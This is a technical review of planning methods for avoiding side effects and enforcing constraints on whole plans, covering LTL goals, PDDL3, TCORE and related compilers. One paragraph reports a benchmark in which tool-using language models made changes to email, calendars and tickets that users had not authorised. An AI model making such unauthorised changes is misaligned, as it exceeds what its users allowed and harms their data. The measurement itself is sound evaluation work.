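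To preserve facts, the compilation creates two bookkeeping actions for every condition outside the goal. One has cost 0 and requires the condition to have its original value, while the other has cost 1 and requires the value to have changed. The new goal forces the planner to use one of the two for each condition.

To preserve policies, the user supplies a plan for each of the other agents' goals. Regression through the last k steps of that plan gives the condition under which those steps still reach the goal. If this condition is true for some k, from zero up to the full length of the plan, there is no penalty. Otherwise the penalty is the weight of the goal.

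To preserve goals, the planner has to find the other agents' plans itself. A special action copies the state that the first agent leaves behind. The planner then tries to reach each goal using the actions of that goal's agent, restoring the copied state before each attempt. Each goal it does not reach adds its weight to the penalty.

The experiments covered twelve small problems. Two of them were copies of a third problem with irrelevant duplicate objects added, so the table gives totals for the remaining ten. In those ten, the other agents had 52 policies and 27 goals, all with weight 1. A dash means that Klassen and colleagues did not report the number.

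| Type of plan | Facts changed | Policies disabled | Goals blocked | Planning time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4 to 0.5 s |
| Fact-preserving | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6.2 to 20.2 s |
| Policy-preserving | – | 11 | – | 4.9 to 10.4 s |
| Goal-preserving | – | – | 1 | 14.1 to 97.2 s |

Preserving facts reduced the number of changes by about a third but did little to help other agents. In one problem, robots paint floor tiles and cannot stand on them afterwards. There, the fact-preserving plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Planning that took the other agents' policies into account worked much better, although in two of the ten problems it saved none of them. Klassen and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the choice of problems.

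The compilation also takes time. It took 0.9 seconds for one problem about moving crates, and about 50 seconds when the problem included two irrelevant duplicates of each object.

They acknowledge that their method considers only the next goal that somebody will pursue, and that the other agents wait until the first has finished. A plan that protects the listed goals may also do more damage to goals that nobody listed.

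### Successors since 2022

A fact-preserving planner ignores the cost of the original actions, so it will accept a much longer plan to avoid one side effect. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) minimise the plan's cost plus a chosen weight times its disruption. Disruption is the number of conditions that differ between the first and last states, including those the goal requires to change.

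Their "lazy" compilation counts the differences at the end, much as Klassen and colleagues do. Their "eager" compilation adds a penalty to an action for each condition the action changes from its initial value. It needs no extra actions, but it also penalizes temporary changes. If the parcel robot goes from A to C to D, the lazy count for its position is two, because "at A" and "at D" have changed. The eager count is three, because it includes "at C". The route through B has the same counts, so neither compilation keeps the robot out of B.

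Pozanco and colleagues tested 1,847 standard planning tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. With a weight of 1, their planner solved 948 of the original tasks, 893 after the eager compilation and only 123 after the lazy one. Exact counting therefore seems practical only for small problems. In most tasks, the lowest-cost plan caused as little disruption as the plans from either compilation. In one satellite task, however, the lazy method reduced the number of changes from eight to three while raising the plan's cost from 9 to 12. The eager method sometimes caused more disruption than ordinary planning.

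Other researchers have applied similar ideas to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. One method, attainable utility preservation, penalises actions that greatly change the agent's ability to earn other rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by replacing the fixed penalty weight with one that changes during operation. This gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Preserving the agent's own abilities does not always protect others. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where it can still use the object but a shorter robot can't. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) describes a learning agent that also considers the future welfare and abilities of others.

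Language models that act through software tools can cause the kind of damage that Weld and Etzioni feared from softbots. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted all others as violations. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and every run automatically counted as successful. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of all runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with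 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

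## Goals about the whole course of a plan, 1996 to 2013

In 1996, Bacchus and Kabanza proposed that a goal should describe acceptable sequences of states instead of acceptable final states. A plan is correct if running it produces one of those sequences. Researchers call these temporally extended goals. Bacchus and Kabanza wrote them in a version of LTL that can express safety goals, maintenance goals and deadlines as well as ordinary goals. Their planner, TLPlan, searches for plans that satisfy these goals.

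Kabanza and Thiébaux list several common types of goal in *Search Control in Planning for Temporally Extended Goals*. An ordinary goal f becomes F G f, because f has to become true at some point and then stay true. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb corresponds to f → G f, and their restore corresponds to f → F G f. In a guard goal, G (c → F f), the agent must achieve f whenever c is true.

Baral, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Complexity and approximation studies of finding polynomially bounded length plans*, express "closed doors must not be opened" as G (s → X s), where s means that the door is shut. This formula protects a door from the moment it is shut, whereas s → G s protects only a door that starts out shut. If the fire door is open at the start, and the robot shuts it and then opens it again, the plan violates the first formula but satisfies the second.

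### Rewriting the goal after each step

TLPlan builds plans forward from the initial state, one action at a time. To check an unfinished plan, it uses formula progression, which splits the goal into a condition on the current state and a new goal for the states that follow. The main rules are:

- A condition without temporal operators becomes true or false, depending on the current state.
- X φ becomes φ.
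- G φ becomes "the progression of φ, and G φ".
- F φ becomes "the progression of φ, or F φ".
- φ U ψ becomes "the progression of ψ, or both the progression of φ and φ U ψ".

If the whole goal becomes false, no continuation can satisfy it, and the planner abandons that branch of the search.

Let the robot's goal be G ¬b ∧ F d, which means it must never be in B and must be at D at some point. In the initial state the robot is at A, so ¬b is true and G ¬b becomes "true and G ¬b", which simplifies to G ¬b. Since d is false, F d becomes "false or F d", which simplifies to F d, so the goal has not changed. The table shows what happens next.

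| Trajectory so far | What remains of G ¬b | What remains of F d | The planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | G ¬b | F d | continues |
| A, B | false | F d | cuts the branch |
| A, C | G ¬b | F d | continues |
| A, C, D | G ¬b | true | accepts the plan |

Cutting the branch at B also removes every longer plan that begins with A, B. G ¬b remains in the last row because later states could still violate it. TLPlan accepts the plan because it assumes the final state repeats forever, and a robot that stays at D never enters B.

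When a goal has a deadline, the remaining goal tracks how many steps are left. Suppose the fire door is open at the start, nobody else touches it, and it must never stay open for more than two steps. The goal is G (s ∨ X s ∨ X X s). After the initial state, the planner has the additional goal s ∨ X s, so the door must be shut in one of the next two states. If the robot moves to C, this additional goal becomes s, and the door must be shut in the next state. But the robot can only shut the door from A. Whether it waits, goes back to A or goes on to D, the door is still open one step later, so the planner cuts all three branches. C was already a dead end, but progression could not detect this because it does not consider what the robot can do next.

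### Why progression does not lead to the goal

Kabanza and Thiébaux point out that progression never turns an unmet liveness requirement, such as F d, into "false". The formula is the same at A and at C, so the planner cannot use it to guide the robot towards D.

For ordinary goals, TLPlan makes up for this with advice from human experts, also written in temporal logic. For example, a robot holding an object that belongs in a particular room should keep hold of it until it gets there. This rule depends on the object's goal location, so it needs a fixed set of goal states. Temporally extended goals have no such set, so TLPlan switches the advice off for them.

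Kabanza and Thiébaux restored TLPlan's ability to use advice with goals about the whole course of a plan. They translate the goal into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trajectory and accepts it if the machine passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The conditions for moving towards an accepting state then serve as a series of ordinary goals, and the planner can apply the advice to each. In one test, a health care robot had to take an object to another room. Without advice, TLPlan took 5.88 seconds and produced a plan of 2,448 steps. The extended planner took 0.04 seconds and produced a plan of six steps.

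Automata also avoid the repeated growth of formulas during progression. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, note that a step of progression can double the length of a formula, and that for some formulas no amount of simplification prevents exponential growth. An automaton can also be exponentially larger than the formula, but the planner builds it only once and then needs constant time for each new state. The difference hardly matters for simple prohibitions, since G ¬b never grows.

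### Constraints in PDDL3

Gerevini and Long (2005) added goals of this kind to PDDL in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*. They designed the extension for the fifth International Planning Competition, which was to give more weight to plan quality. In the table, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state.

| Constraint | Requirement on the trajectory |
|---|---|
| (always φ) | φ is true in every state |
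| (sometime φ) | φ is true in at least one state |
| (at-most-once φ) | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch of states |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state |
| (within t φ) | φ is true in some state no later than time t |
| (always-within t φ ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or at most t later |
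| (hold-during t₁ t₂ φ) | φ is true from t₁ until just before t₂ |
| (hold-after t φ) | φ is true after time t |

STRIPS plans have no clock, so time limits are measured in steps, each of which may contain several actions. A user can put constraints in the description of a single problem or of the whole domain. Gerevini and Long intended domain constraints for rules, such as laws and operating procedures, that every plan must respect even though they are not physical limits.

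The constraint (always (not (at-B))) accepts the route through C and rejects the route through B. No STRIPS goal could make this distinction. The constraint (at-most-once (at-B)) lets the robot enter B once and stay there for any length of time.

In PDDL3, a condition without an operator such as "always" still refers to the last state, so that older problems keep their meaning. This makes it easy to misstate a goal like "do not make it worse". For example, "if the door is shut, then always shut" would mean "if the door is shut when the plan ends, then it was shut throughout". The user can avoid this by checking which doors are shut at the start and writing an "always" constraint for each of them.

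The meaning of hold-after is also unclear. Gerevini and Long describe it in words as requiring φ to be true after time t, but in their translation into the other operators, φ only has to be true in the last state of a plan that runs past t. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, translate it as requiring φ in at least one state after step t. Under either translation, a robot told to keep the door shut after step 5 could open it at step 6, as long as the door is shut again at the end.

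PDDL3 does not allow one temporal operator inside another. It includes a few useful combinations, such as sometime-after, which stands for G (φ → F ψ), but a user cannot require, for example, that every truck arriving at a depot stay there until somebody has loaded it. Gerevini and Long accepted this restriction because the competing teams had little time to adapt their planners. They also left out "next", partly because an unrelated action elsewhere in the plan might produce the next state.

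Preconditions cannot contain temporal operators either, because they apply only to the state in which the action starts. The rule "the robot may unload the parcel only if it has never been in B" can't be a precondition unless the user adds a condition that records whether the robot has been there. Later compilers relied on such extra conditions to turn these constraints into ordinary planning problems.

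### When a prohibition becomes a price

PDDL3 also lets users mark a goal or constraint as a preference, which a valid plan may violate. The user gives a formula for scoring plans, which can include a penalty for each violated preference, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest score.

Gerevini and Long illustrate this with a person who has to finish three jobs and would also like to take a coffee break, to take it when others do, and to review a paper. Each hour of work costs 5, and the penalties for missing the three wishes are 2, 4 and 1. A plan that fulfils every wish takes eight hours and costs 40. A plan that fulfils none of them takes four hours and costs 20 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 27, so it is the better plan.

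The same can happen to a prohibition. Suppose the corridor from C to D takes five time units to cross and all other corridors take one. The route through C then scores 6, and the route through B scores 2 plus the penalty for entering B. The best plan, which has the lowest score, goes through B if the penalty is 3 and through C if it is 5. To be sure that the robot stays out of B whenever it can, the user needs a penalty greater than any time the robot could save by entering B, and Gerevini and Long admit that it may be impossible to work out how large that is. They suggest replacing the plan's duration T with 1 − 1/T. For plans that take at least one time unit, this value is between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 1 outweighs any saving of time.

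Even a large penalty doesn't make a preference equivalent to a strict constraint. If the corridor through C is closed, a planner with a strict constraint reports that no plan exists, whereas a planner with a preference sends the robot through B. Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's goal, but a preference always ranks below it. The penalty also applies only once, so after entering B the robot can stay or come back without further penalty. A user who wants to penalize time spent in B could attach the preference to the precondition of every action, since PDDL3 counts those violations each time an action occurs. Preferences also make the search harder to prune, because a branch that enters B may still contain the best plan.

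### What "always" means when the plan ends

TLPlan applies LTL to finite plans by repeating the last state, whereas Gerevini and Long define each operator separately. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi studied LTL on trajectories that end, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. In their version, LTLf, G φ means that φ is true in every state from the current one through the last. X φ requires a next state, so it is false in the last one.

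On infinite trajectories, F G s is stronger than G F s, but on finite trajectories the two formulas are equivalent. G F s requires that, for every state, the door be shut then or later. No state follows the last one, so the door must be shut in the last state, which also satisfies the requirement for every earlier state. F G s also holds exactly when the door is shut in the last state. "Restored eventually" is therefore an ordinary goal about the end of the plan.

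Repeating the last state has the same effect. Bauer and Haslum proved that the two approaches agree on every formula without "next". Both also rule out some goals that make sense for an agent that never stops. Suppose the robot must visit A, and after each visit to A or D it must later visit the other. It could patrol forever, but no finite plan satisfies the goal, because another visit is still due wherever the robot stops. TLPlan reports failure on such goals, while Kabanza and Thiébaux's extension can return a plan that loops.

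De Giacomo and colleagues asked which formulas keep their truth value when a finite trajectory is made infinite. They extended the trajectory with an endless series of "end" events, during which all other conditions are false. Nearly all PDDL3 constraints keep their truth value, as long as their conditions cannot be true when every basic condition is false. The exception is "always". If the door is shut throughout the plan, (always (shut)) is true of the plan but false of the extended trajectory, because "shut" is false during the "end" events.

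(always (shut)) therefore does not guarantee that the door stays shut after the plan ends. Repeating the last state only assumes that nothing changes once the robot has finished. If a passer-by opens the door a minute later, the plan was still correct. Bauer and Haslum mention the stricter option of accepting a plan only if the goal holds whatever happens afterwards. This would reject every plan for G ¬b, since the robot could still enter B later. A user who wants the door to stay shut indefinitely needs a policy that keeps responding to events, which is the subject of separate work on maintenance goals.

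### How much harder planning becomes

In the simplest settings, temporal goals do not change the complexity class of planning. Baral and colleagues show that checking a plan against an LTL goal takes polynomial time. Their method evaluates the smallest parts of the formula in every state, then the parts that contain them, which takes at most about T² · m steps for T states and a formula of length m. Deciding whether a plan of polynomial length exists is therefore NP-complete, as it is for ordinary goals. If the initial state is only partly known, the problem becomes harder because the plan has to work for every possible initial state, but it is still no harder for LTL goals than for ordinary ones.

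Planning for LTL goals is PSPACE-complete when plan length is unlimited, like STRIPS planning. De Giacomo and Vardi (2000), in *Automata-Theoretic Approach to Planning for Temporally Extended Goals*, prove this by combining the planning problem with a Büchi automaton for the goal. Each combined state pairs a world state with an automaton state. A plan exists if some path leads from the start to an accepting combined state and then back to that state. An algorithm can search for such a path while storing only a few combined states at a time.

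The complexity class is a poor guide to the time a planner needs in practice, and Kabanza and Thiébaux note that temporal goals often take more computation. The added computation depends largely on the formula. An automaton for G ¬b needs only one state, so it adds no combined states to the search, and the planner can discard those in which the robot is in B. The deadline for shutting the door requires an automaton that also records how long the door has been open.

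Planning is harder for some other goals. A driver might want every place on a route to be within two steps of a petrol station, whether or not the route passes one. LTL cannot express this goal because it describes only the states that the agent visits. Branching-time logics such as CTL* can also describe states that the agent could reach but does not visit. Planning for goals in these logics is PSPACE-complete even if plans must have polynomial length, according to Baral et al. (2001), in *Computational Complexity of Planning with Temporal Goals*.

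Planning also takes more computation when actions have several possible outcomes, as in the version of the example where C slopes. In *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, De Giacomo and Rubin proved that planning with such actions for goals on finite trajectories is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal formula. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the domain description and doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, with the size of the formula.

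Some of that computation depends on how the user writes the goal. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* reviews logics whose formulas describe the past from the end of the trajectory. Computing a deterministic automaton takes exponentially less time for these logics than for ones that describe the future. Staying out of B is easy to express this way, as a requirement that when the plan ends, the robot is not in B and has never been there.

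## Turning avoid conditions into ordinary planning problems, 2006 to 2025

TLPlan can discard a plan that enters B, but it does not estimate how far the robot is from D. The fastest planners compute such an estimate, called a heuristic, and explore the most promising states first. Most of these planners accept only ordinary problems, in which the goal is a condition on the last state. Researchers have therefore written compilers that translate a problem with constraints on the whole trajectory into an ordinary one whose plans correspond to those of the original. The user can then run any suitable planner on the result, but the compiled problem is larger, sometimes so large that the planner runs out of time or memory before it starts to search.

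### Encoding an automaton

Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search*, translate a temporal goal into a finite automaton and then simulate the automaton inside the planning problem. Suppose the robot must visit C at some point, which is F c in temporal logic. An automaton for this goal needs two states, "waiting" and "done". It starts in "waiting", moves to "done" when the robot is in C, and stays there. The compilation has five steps:

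1. For each automaton state q, add a condition in(q), which is true when the automaton is in q, and a condition before(q), which records whether it was in q one step earlier.
2. Make every action copy the value of in(q) to before(q).
3. Define in(q) by a rule. Here, in(done) is true if before(done) is true, or if before(waiting) is true and the robot is in C.
4. Make before(waiting) true at the start.
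5. Replace the temporal goal with the ordinary goal in(done).

On the route A → C → D, in(done) becomes true at C and is still true at D. It never becomes true on the route A → B → D.

The one-state automaton for G ¬b remains in its state as long as the robot is not in B. Once the robot enters B, the automaton is in no state, so no continuation can satisfy the goal. Baier and McIlraith suggest giving every action the precondition that the automaton is still in some state. The planner then prunes dead-end branches, as TLPlan does by progression.

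If a robot has to visit ten cells in any order, a single automaton needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each possible set of visited cells. Using a separate two-state automaton for each cell reduces the total to 20. In Baier and McIlraith's tests, the number of states in the automaton never exceeded the size of the formula.

Baier and McIlraith compared their compiler with TLPlan on 64 problems about travel, deliveries and a robot that moves objects between rooms. The compiler, used with a version of the heuristic planner FF, solved 60. TLPlan solved 35, even though they gave it extra advice about each domain. On 16 of those 35, the compiled version was at least 100 times faster. Baier and McIlraith did not find this surprising, since TLPlan searches without a heuristic.

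### What a heuristic can miss

FF and many other planners estimate the distance to the goal by solving a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. The simplified problem is much easier to solve, but it can hide a violation of an avoid condition.

Suppose the building has a fifth cell, E. The robot can enter E from A, but the only exit from E leads to B. A simple compiler might represent "not in B" with a complementary atom, off-B, and require it in the goal and in every action's precondition. Off-B is true in E, so the robot can move to B, but off-B is then false and no further action is possible, so E is a dead end.

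The heuristic, however, estimates that D is two steps from E, the same as from A. In the simplified problem, moving to B makes at-B true without making off-B false, so the robot can go on to D. The planner therefore can't rank A above E until it has tried the moves out of E.

If the compiler instead removes every move into B, E has no exit even in the simplified problem, so the planner detects the dead end immediately. Both compiled problems permit the same deliveries, but this one gives the planner much better guidance.

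### Using regression to block a violation

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) describes a compiler called TCORE that blocks an action before it can cause a violation. TCORE uses regression, as Weld and Etzioni's planner did, to find out what must be true before an action.

For an action a and a condition f, let Γ_f(a) be the circumstances in which a makes f true, and Γ_¬f(a) the circumstances in which a makes f false. To regress a formula φ through a, TCORE replaces every atom f in φ with

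Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a)).

f is true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it is already true and the action does not make it false. The resulting formula, R(φ, a), is true before the action exactly when φ is true after it.

For the constraint (always φ), TCORE adds R(φ, a) to the preconditions of each action a. In the robot example φ is ¬at-B, and the formula gives these results:

| Move | Makes at-B true? | Makes at-B false? | R(¬at-B, move) |
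|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | yes | no | false |
| E to B | yes | no | false |
| A to C | no | no | ¬at-B |
| B to D | no | yes | true |

The robot can never make a move whose precondition is "false", so the moves into B disappear. Regression leaves the formula unchanged for the move from A to C, so TCORE adds nothing to that move. A move that does not affect at-B cannot cause a violation. Over all the moves, the added precondition amounts to "the destination is not B". If the robot starts in B, TCORE reports that the problem has no solution.

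The heuristic can still be wrong when an avoid condition combines several facts. Suppose the robot must never be at D while the fire door is open. Regression adds the precondition "the door is shut" to the moves into D. If the door is shut now and a later step opens it, the simplified problem treats the door as both open and shut, so the robot can still enter D.

### Which constraints need memory

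A planner can enforce "always" using only the current state and the next action. Other constraints depend on what happened earlier. For example, the state "robot at D" does not record whether the robot has visited C. TCORE therefore adds conditions, called monitoring atoms, that store the relevant part of the past.

| Constraint | Extra condition | Effect on the compiled problem |
|---|---|---|
| (always φ) | none | no action may make φ false |
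| (at-most-once φ) | "φ has been true" | no action may make φ true a second time |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | "ψ has been true" | no action may make φ true until ψ has been true |
| (sometime φ) | "satisfied" | "satisfied" becomes a goal |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | "satisfied" | "satisfied" becomes a goal, but φ without ψ makes it false again |

For (at-most-once (at-B)), the robot's first move into B also sets a fact recording that at-B has been true. TCORE's new precondition then blocks any move into B if the robot has been there before and is not there now. For (sometime (at-C)), a move into C sets a fact recording that the constraint is satisfied, and no later action makes that fact false.

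The first three constraints in the table are safety properties, so TCORE can block the action that would complete a bad prefix. The other two may be unsatisfied for most of the plan, so TCORE checks them only at the end.

Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems in five domains from the 2006 planning competition. These problems originally had only preferences, so the researchers collected plans from other planners and turned the preferences those plans satisfied into strict constraints. Each system had 30 minutes per problem. TCORE and the two other compilers passed their output to LAMA, a fast heuristic planner. The remaining three systems handle PDDL3 directly.

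| System | Problems solved out of 416 |
|---|---|
| TCORE | 311 |
| Baier and McIlraith's automaton compiler | 235 |
| OPTIC | 228 |
| MIPS-XXL | 143 |
| SGPlan | 50 |
| Torres and Baier's compiler, with output of polynomial size | 19 |

TCORE's largest lead was in the planetary rovers domain, where it solved 92 of 94 problems and the automaton compiler solved 35. In TPP, a domain about buying goods at several markets, the automaton compiler solved 58 of 98 problems and TCORE solved 22. TCORE has to list every concrete action before it can compute a regression, and for several TPP problems it never finished the list. OPTIC was usually faster on the problems it solved, but it ran out of time on many that TCORE solved.

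### Predicting that a violation is unavoidable

Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, studied the case where the only constraint is that some formula φ, without temporal operators, be false in every state. They tried three compilations:

- *Preconditions.* Add ¬φ to the precondition of every action and to the goal.
- *Automaton.* Encode an automaton for G ¬φ, with extra actions that update it after each ordinary action.
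- *Axiom.* Define a new condition "avoid" that is true whenever φ is true, and require it to be false in every precondition and in the goal.

They compared these with a method that needs no compilation, in which the planner searches the original problem and discards every state where φ is true.

Compilation can take a lot of computation because the planner they used rewrites each precondition as a list of alternatives before it searches. Suppose φ holds if a truck has used both roads in any of 20 pairs. Its negation requires that, for each pair, the truck has not used the first road or has not used the second. Listing the alternatives gives up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The first compilation repeats this work for every action, the automaton requires it only once, and the axiom avoids most of it.

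Discarding bad states takes little computation, but the planner may waste time on states from which a violation is unavoidable. In cell E, for example, the robot is not in B but must pass through B to reach D. Methods that look for ordinary dead ends miss this because the robot can physically go from E through B to D. Steinmetz and colleagues adapted two existing methods to detect such cases.

#### Traps

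An ordinary trap is a set of states that contains no goal state and that no action leads out of. Steinmetz and colleagues relax both requirements. Their traps may contain a goal state if the avoid condition φ is true there, and an action may lead out of the trap if φ is true in the state before or after it. No plan that respects the avoid condition can reach the goal from inside such a trap.

In the example, the states where the robot is in B or E form a trap. The move from E to B stays inside the trap, and every move out starts in B. E is part of the trap only because the robot has a delivery to make. The robot could wait in E forever without entering B, so E still belongs to what later work on shields calls the winning region.

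One algorithm for finding traps begins with every combination of k facts and removes the ones that cannot belong. With k = 1 and only the robot's position to consider, it works as follows:

1. Start with A, B, C, D and E.
2. Remove D, because it satisfies the goal without violating the avoid condition.
3. Remove C, because the robot can move from there to D.
4. Remove A, because the robot can move from there to C.
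5. Stop, because the only exit from E leads to B, where the avoid condition is true.

The planner can then discard any state in which the robot is in E, whatever the position of the fire door.

Another algorithm learns traps during the search. Suppose the planner has explored a state with the robot in E, the parcel on board and the door open, and has discarded every new state that follows from it. The algorithm keeps only the facts needed to prove the dead end. Here "robot in E" is enough, so the planner also avoids E when the door is shut. The algorithm can also start with the traps that the first algorithm finds.

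#### Abstraction

The other method groups states into blocks and searches for a path from block to block. The planner can discard all the states in a block if every path from that block to the goal goes through a block where φ is always true.

The result depends on the grouping. If C and E are in the same block, the block has a move to D, so E appears safe. The method refines the grouping by testing a path from the abstract problem in the real one. A path that enters the block at E and continues to D fails, because the robot cannot move from E to D. The method then splits the block into C and E, and E's only exit leads to a block that violates the avoid condition.

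Steinmetz and colleagues tested two ways of including φ in this process. The "integrated" version checks for φ while it follows a path in the real problem. The "detached" version first splits any block on the path that mixes states where φ is true with states where it is false.

#### Results

Steinmetz and colleagues took some of their test problems from six existing domains whose action descriptions already contained hidden avoid conditions. In one, according to a technical appendix, an elevator must never carry passengers from two hostile groups at once. The other problems were about transport. For these, they repeatedly found a valid plan and forbade a combination of two or three road connections it used, until no valid plan was left. They dropped the last prohibition to get a solvable version.

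The table gives the number of problems solved within 30 minutes for three tasks: finding any plan, finding a plan of lowest cost, and proving that no plan exists. The axiom compilation has no result for lowest cost because the planner used for that task does not support axioms. Both abstractions had a limit of 100,000 blocks.

| Method | Any plan (of 573) | Lowest cost (of 573) | No plan exists (of 290) |
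|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition compilation | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Automaton compilation | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Axiom compilation | 152 | – | 65 |
| Discarding bad states | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Traps, k = 2 | 279 | 196 | 125 |
| Learned traps, starting from k = 2 | 279 | 198 | 139 |
| Integrated abstraction | 260 | 183 | 84 |
| Detached abstraction | 139 | 69 | 101 |

The simplest method beat all three compilations by a wide margin. However, Steinmetz and colleagues did not test TCORE, whose regression leaves most actions unchanged, so the comparison does not show that compilation is always worse.

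Traps helped most with unsolvable problems. In a cave-diving domain, hiring one diver can rule out hiring another later. Steinmetz and colleagues made these rules circular, which made it impossible to hire all the required divers. Discarding bad states alone proved 7 of the 20 problems unsolvable, while traps with k = 2 proved all 20 unsolvable.

On solvable problems, traps added little, and abstraction often did worse than no prediction. In three of the domains, a violation becomes unavoidable only when it occurs, so there is nothing to predict and the extra computation is wasted. Traps with k = 4 or more usually took too long to compute. Exploring fewer states also did not always lead to solving more problems. In one transport problem, learned traps cut the number of states visited by a factor of 76,000, but across all solvable transport problems they raised the number solved only from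 52 to 55.

### Compiling without listing every action

A planning language describes an action once, with parameters, as in "move from x to y". Grounding lists every concrete action by substituting objects for the parameters. An action with k parameters and n objects can have up to nᵏ concrete versions. With 100 blocks, an action that picks up a tower of two blocks has 9,900 versions, one for each ordered pair of different blocks. An action with four parameters and 100 objects can have up to 100 million.

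Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, present two compilers that keep the parameters. The first, LiftedTCORE, extends regression to actions with parameters. The action "move from x to y" makes "robot at y" true, so it makes "robot at B" true exactly when y = B. Similarly, it makes "robot at B" false when x = B. The regression of "robot at B" is therefore

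(y = B) ∨ (at-B ∧ ¬(x = B)).

The robot must be at x to leave it, so at-B implies x = B, and the second part is always false. The new precondition is the negation of the first part, y ≠ B. This one formula covers every move, however many cells the building has.

The second compiler, LCC (Lifted Constraint Compiler), adds the same checks to every action without using regression. The checks test the current state instead of the next one, so a robot with LCC's preconditions can enter B but can do nothing afterwards. Since a plan might end with a violation, LCC also adds a final action that checks the last state. LCC compiles faster, but the planner detects each violation one step late.

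Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the compilers on 280 problems in the seven domains of the 2023 planning competition. Half had constraints about particular objects, and half had constraints with "every" or "some". The table gives average sizes and times, with separate values for the two halves where they differ.

| | LiftedTCORE | LCC | TCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 7 | 8 | 21,000 |
| Effects | 58 and 60 | 63 and 67 | 95,000 and 96,000 |
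| Compilation time | 0.023 and 0.081 s | 0.003 s | 4.5 and 6.0 s |
| Problems solved | 238 | 246 | 245 |

TCORE's largest output had 411,000 actions and 1.8 million effects. The lifted output has about 1/3,000 as many actions, but the planners solved about as many problems with either. One reason is that LAMA grounds the problem anyway after compilation. Mantenoglou and colleagues expect a larger benefit once planners that work directly with parameters can handle more complex actions. Baier and McIlraith's compiler also keeps parameters, but planners solved only 158 problems with it, partly because it could not handle two domains.

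The lifted compilers did badly when there were hundreds of constraints. On the 2021 test problems, excluding one domain that was already grounded, TCORE solved 227 and the automaton compiler 161, while the lifted compilers LCC and LiftedTCORE solved 49 and 39. The lifted compilers could not run on one of the remaining domains, but they did worse than TCORE on all the others too. A constraint may concern only a few concrete actions, which TCORE can change individually. A lifted compiler has to change the general action, whose precondition then grows with every constraint. LAMA often ran out of memory before it could start searching.

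### Soft goals as action costs

A soft goal, like a preference in PDDL3, is one that a plan may leave unmet, but with a loss of utility. Utility is the total value of the soft goals the plan achieves minus the cost of its actions, so the planner seems to need a way to decide which soft goals are worth achieving.

Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, show that a planner that minimises action costs can already do this. Klassen and colleagues later adapted the method to count side effects. For each soft goal p with value u(p), the compiler adds a strict goal p′ and two actions that achieve it:

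- *collect(p)* costs nothing and requires p to be true.
- *forgo(p)* costs u(p) and requires p to be false.

As in Klassen and colleagues' version, the planner can use these actions only after the ordinary part of the plan ends. It must use exactly one for each soft goal.

Suppose the fire door is open at the start, each of the robot's actions costs 1, and the user values a shut door at 3. If the robot goes straight to D, its moves cost 2 and forgoing the soft goal costs 3, for a total of 5. If it shuts the door first, its actions cost 3 and collecting the soft goal costs 0, for a total of 3. The second plan has the lower cost and the higher utility, 0 instead of −2. In general, the cost of a compiled plan is the total value of all soft goals minus the plan's utility. That total is the same for every plan, so the compiled plan with the lowest cost always has the highest utility.

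The order of the collect and forgo actions does not affect the plan's cost, but a planner might still try every order, and ten soft goals can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Keyder and Geffner therefore fix one order in advance. Another group had found that an earlier version of the compilation gave worse plans than a planner built for soft goals, which Keyder and Geffner attribute to an uninformative heuristic and the lack of a fixed order.

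In their own tests, the best planner designed for soft goals found optimal plans for 71 of 180 competition problems, and the best ordinary planner found them for 78 after compilation. On 97 of 110 problems where plans did not have to be optimal, LAMA found the best plan of any planner tested, while the best specialised planner did so on 34.

The same method can express a penalty, because a penalty of 10 for ending in B produces the same ranking of plans as a reward of 10 for ending elsewhere. Like a final negative goal, however, the penalty applies only to the last state, so the robot can pass through B without incurring it.

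Percassi and Gerevini, in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, extended this line of work to preferences about the whole trajectory, and TCORE is a revision of their approach for strict constraints. A strict "always" constraint blocks the move into B, so no later state has to record that the robot was there. If "always" is only a preference, the robot may enter B, and the problem then needs an extra condition that records the violation and stays true until the end of the plan, when the penalty is applied.

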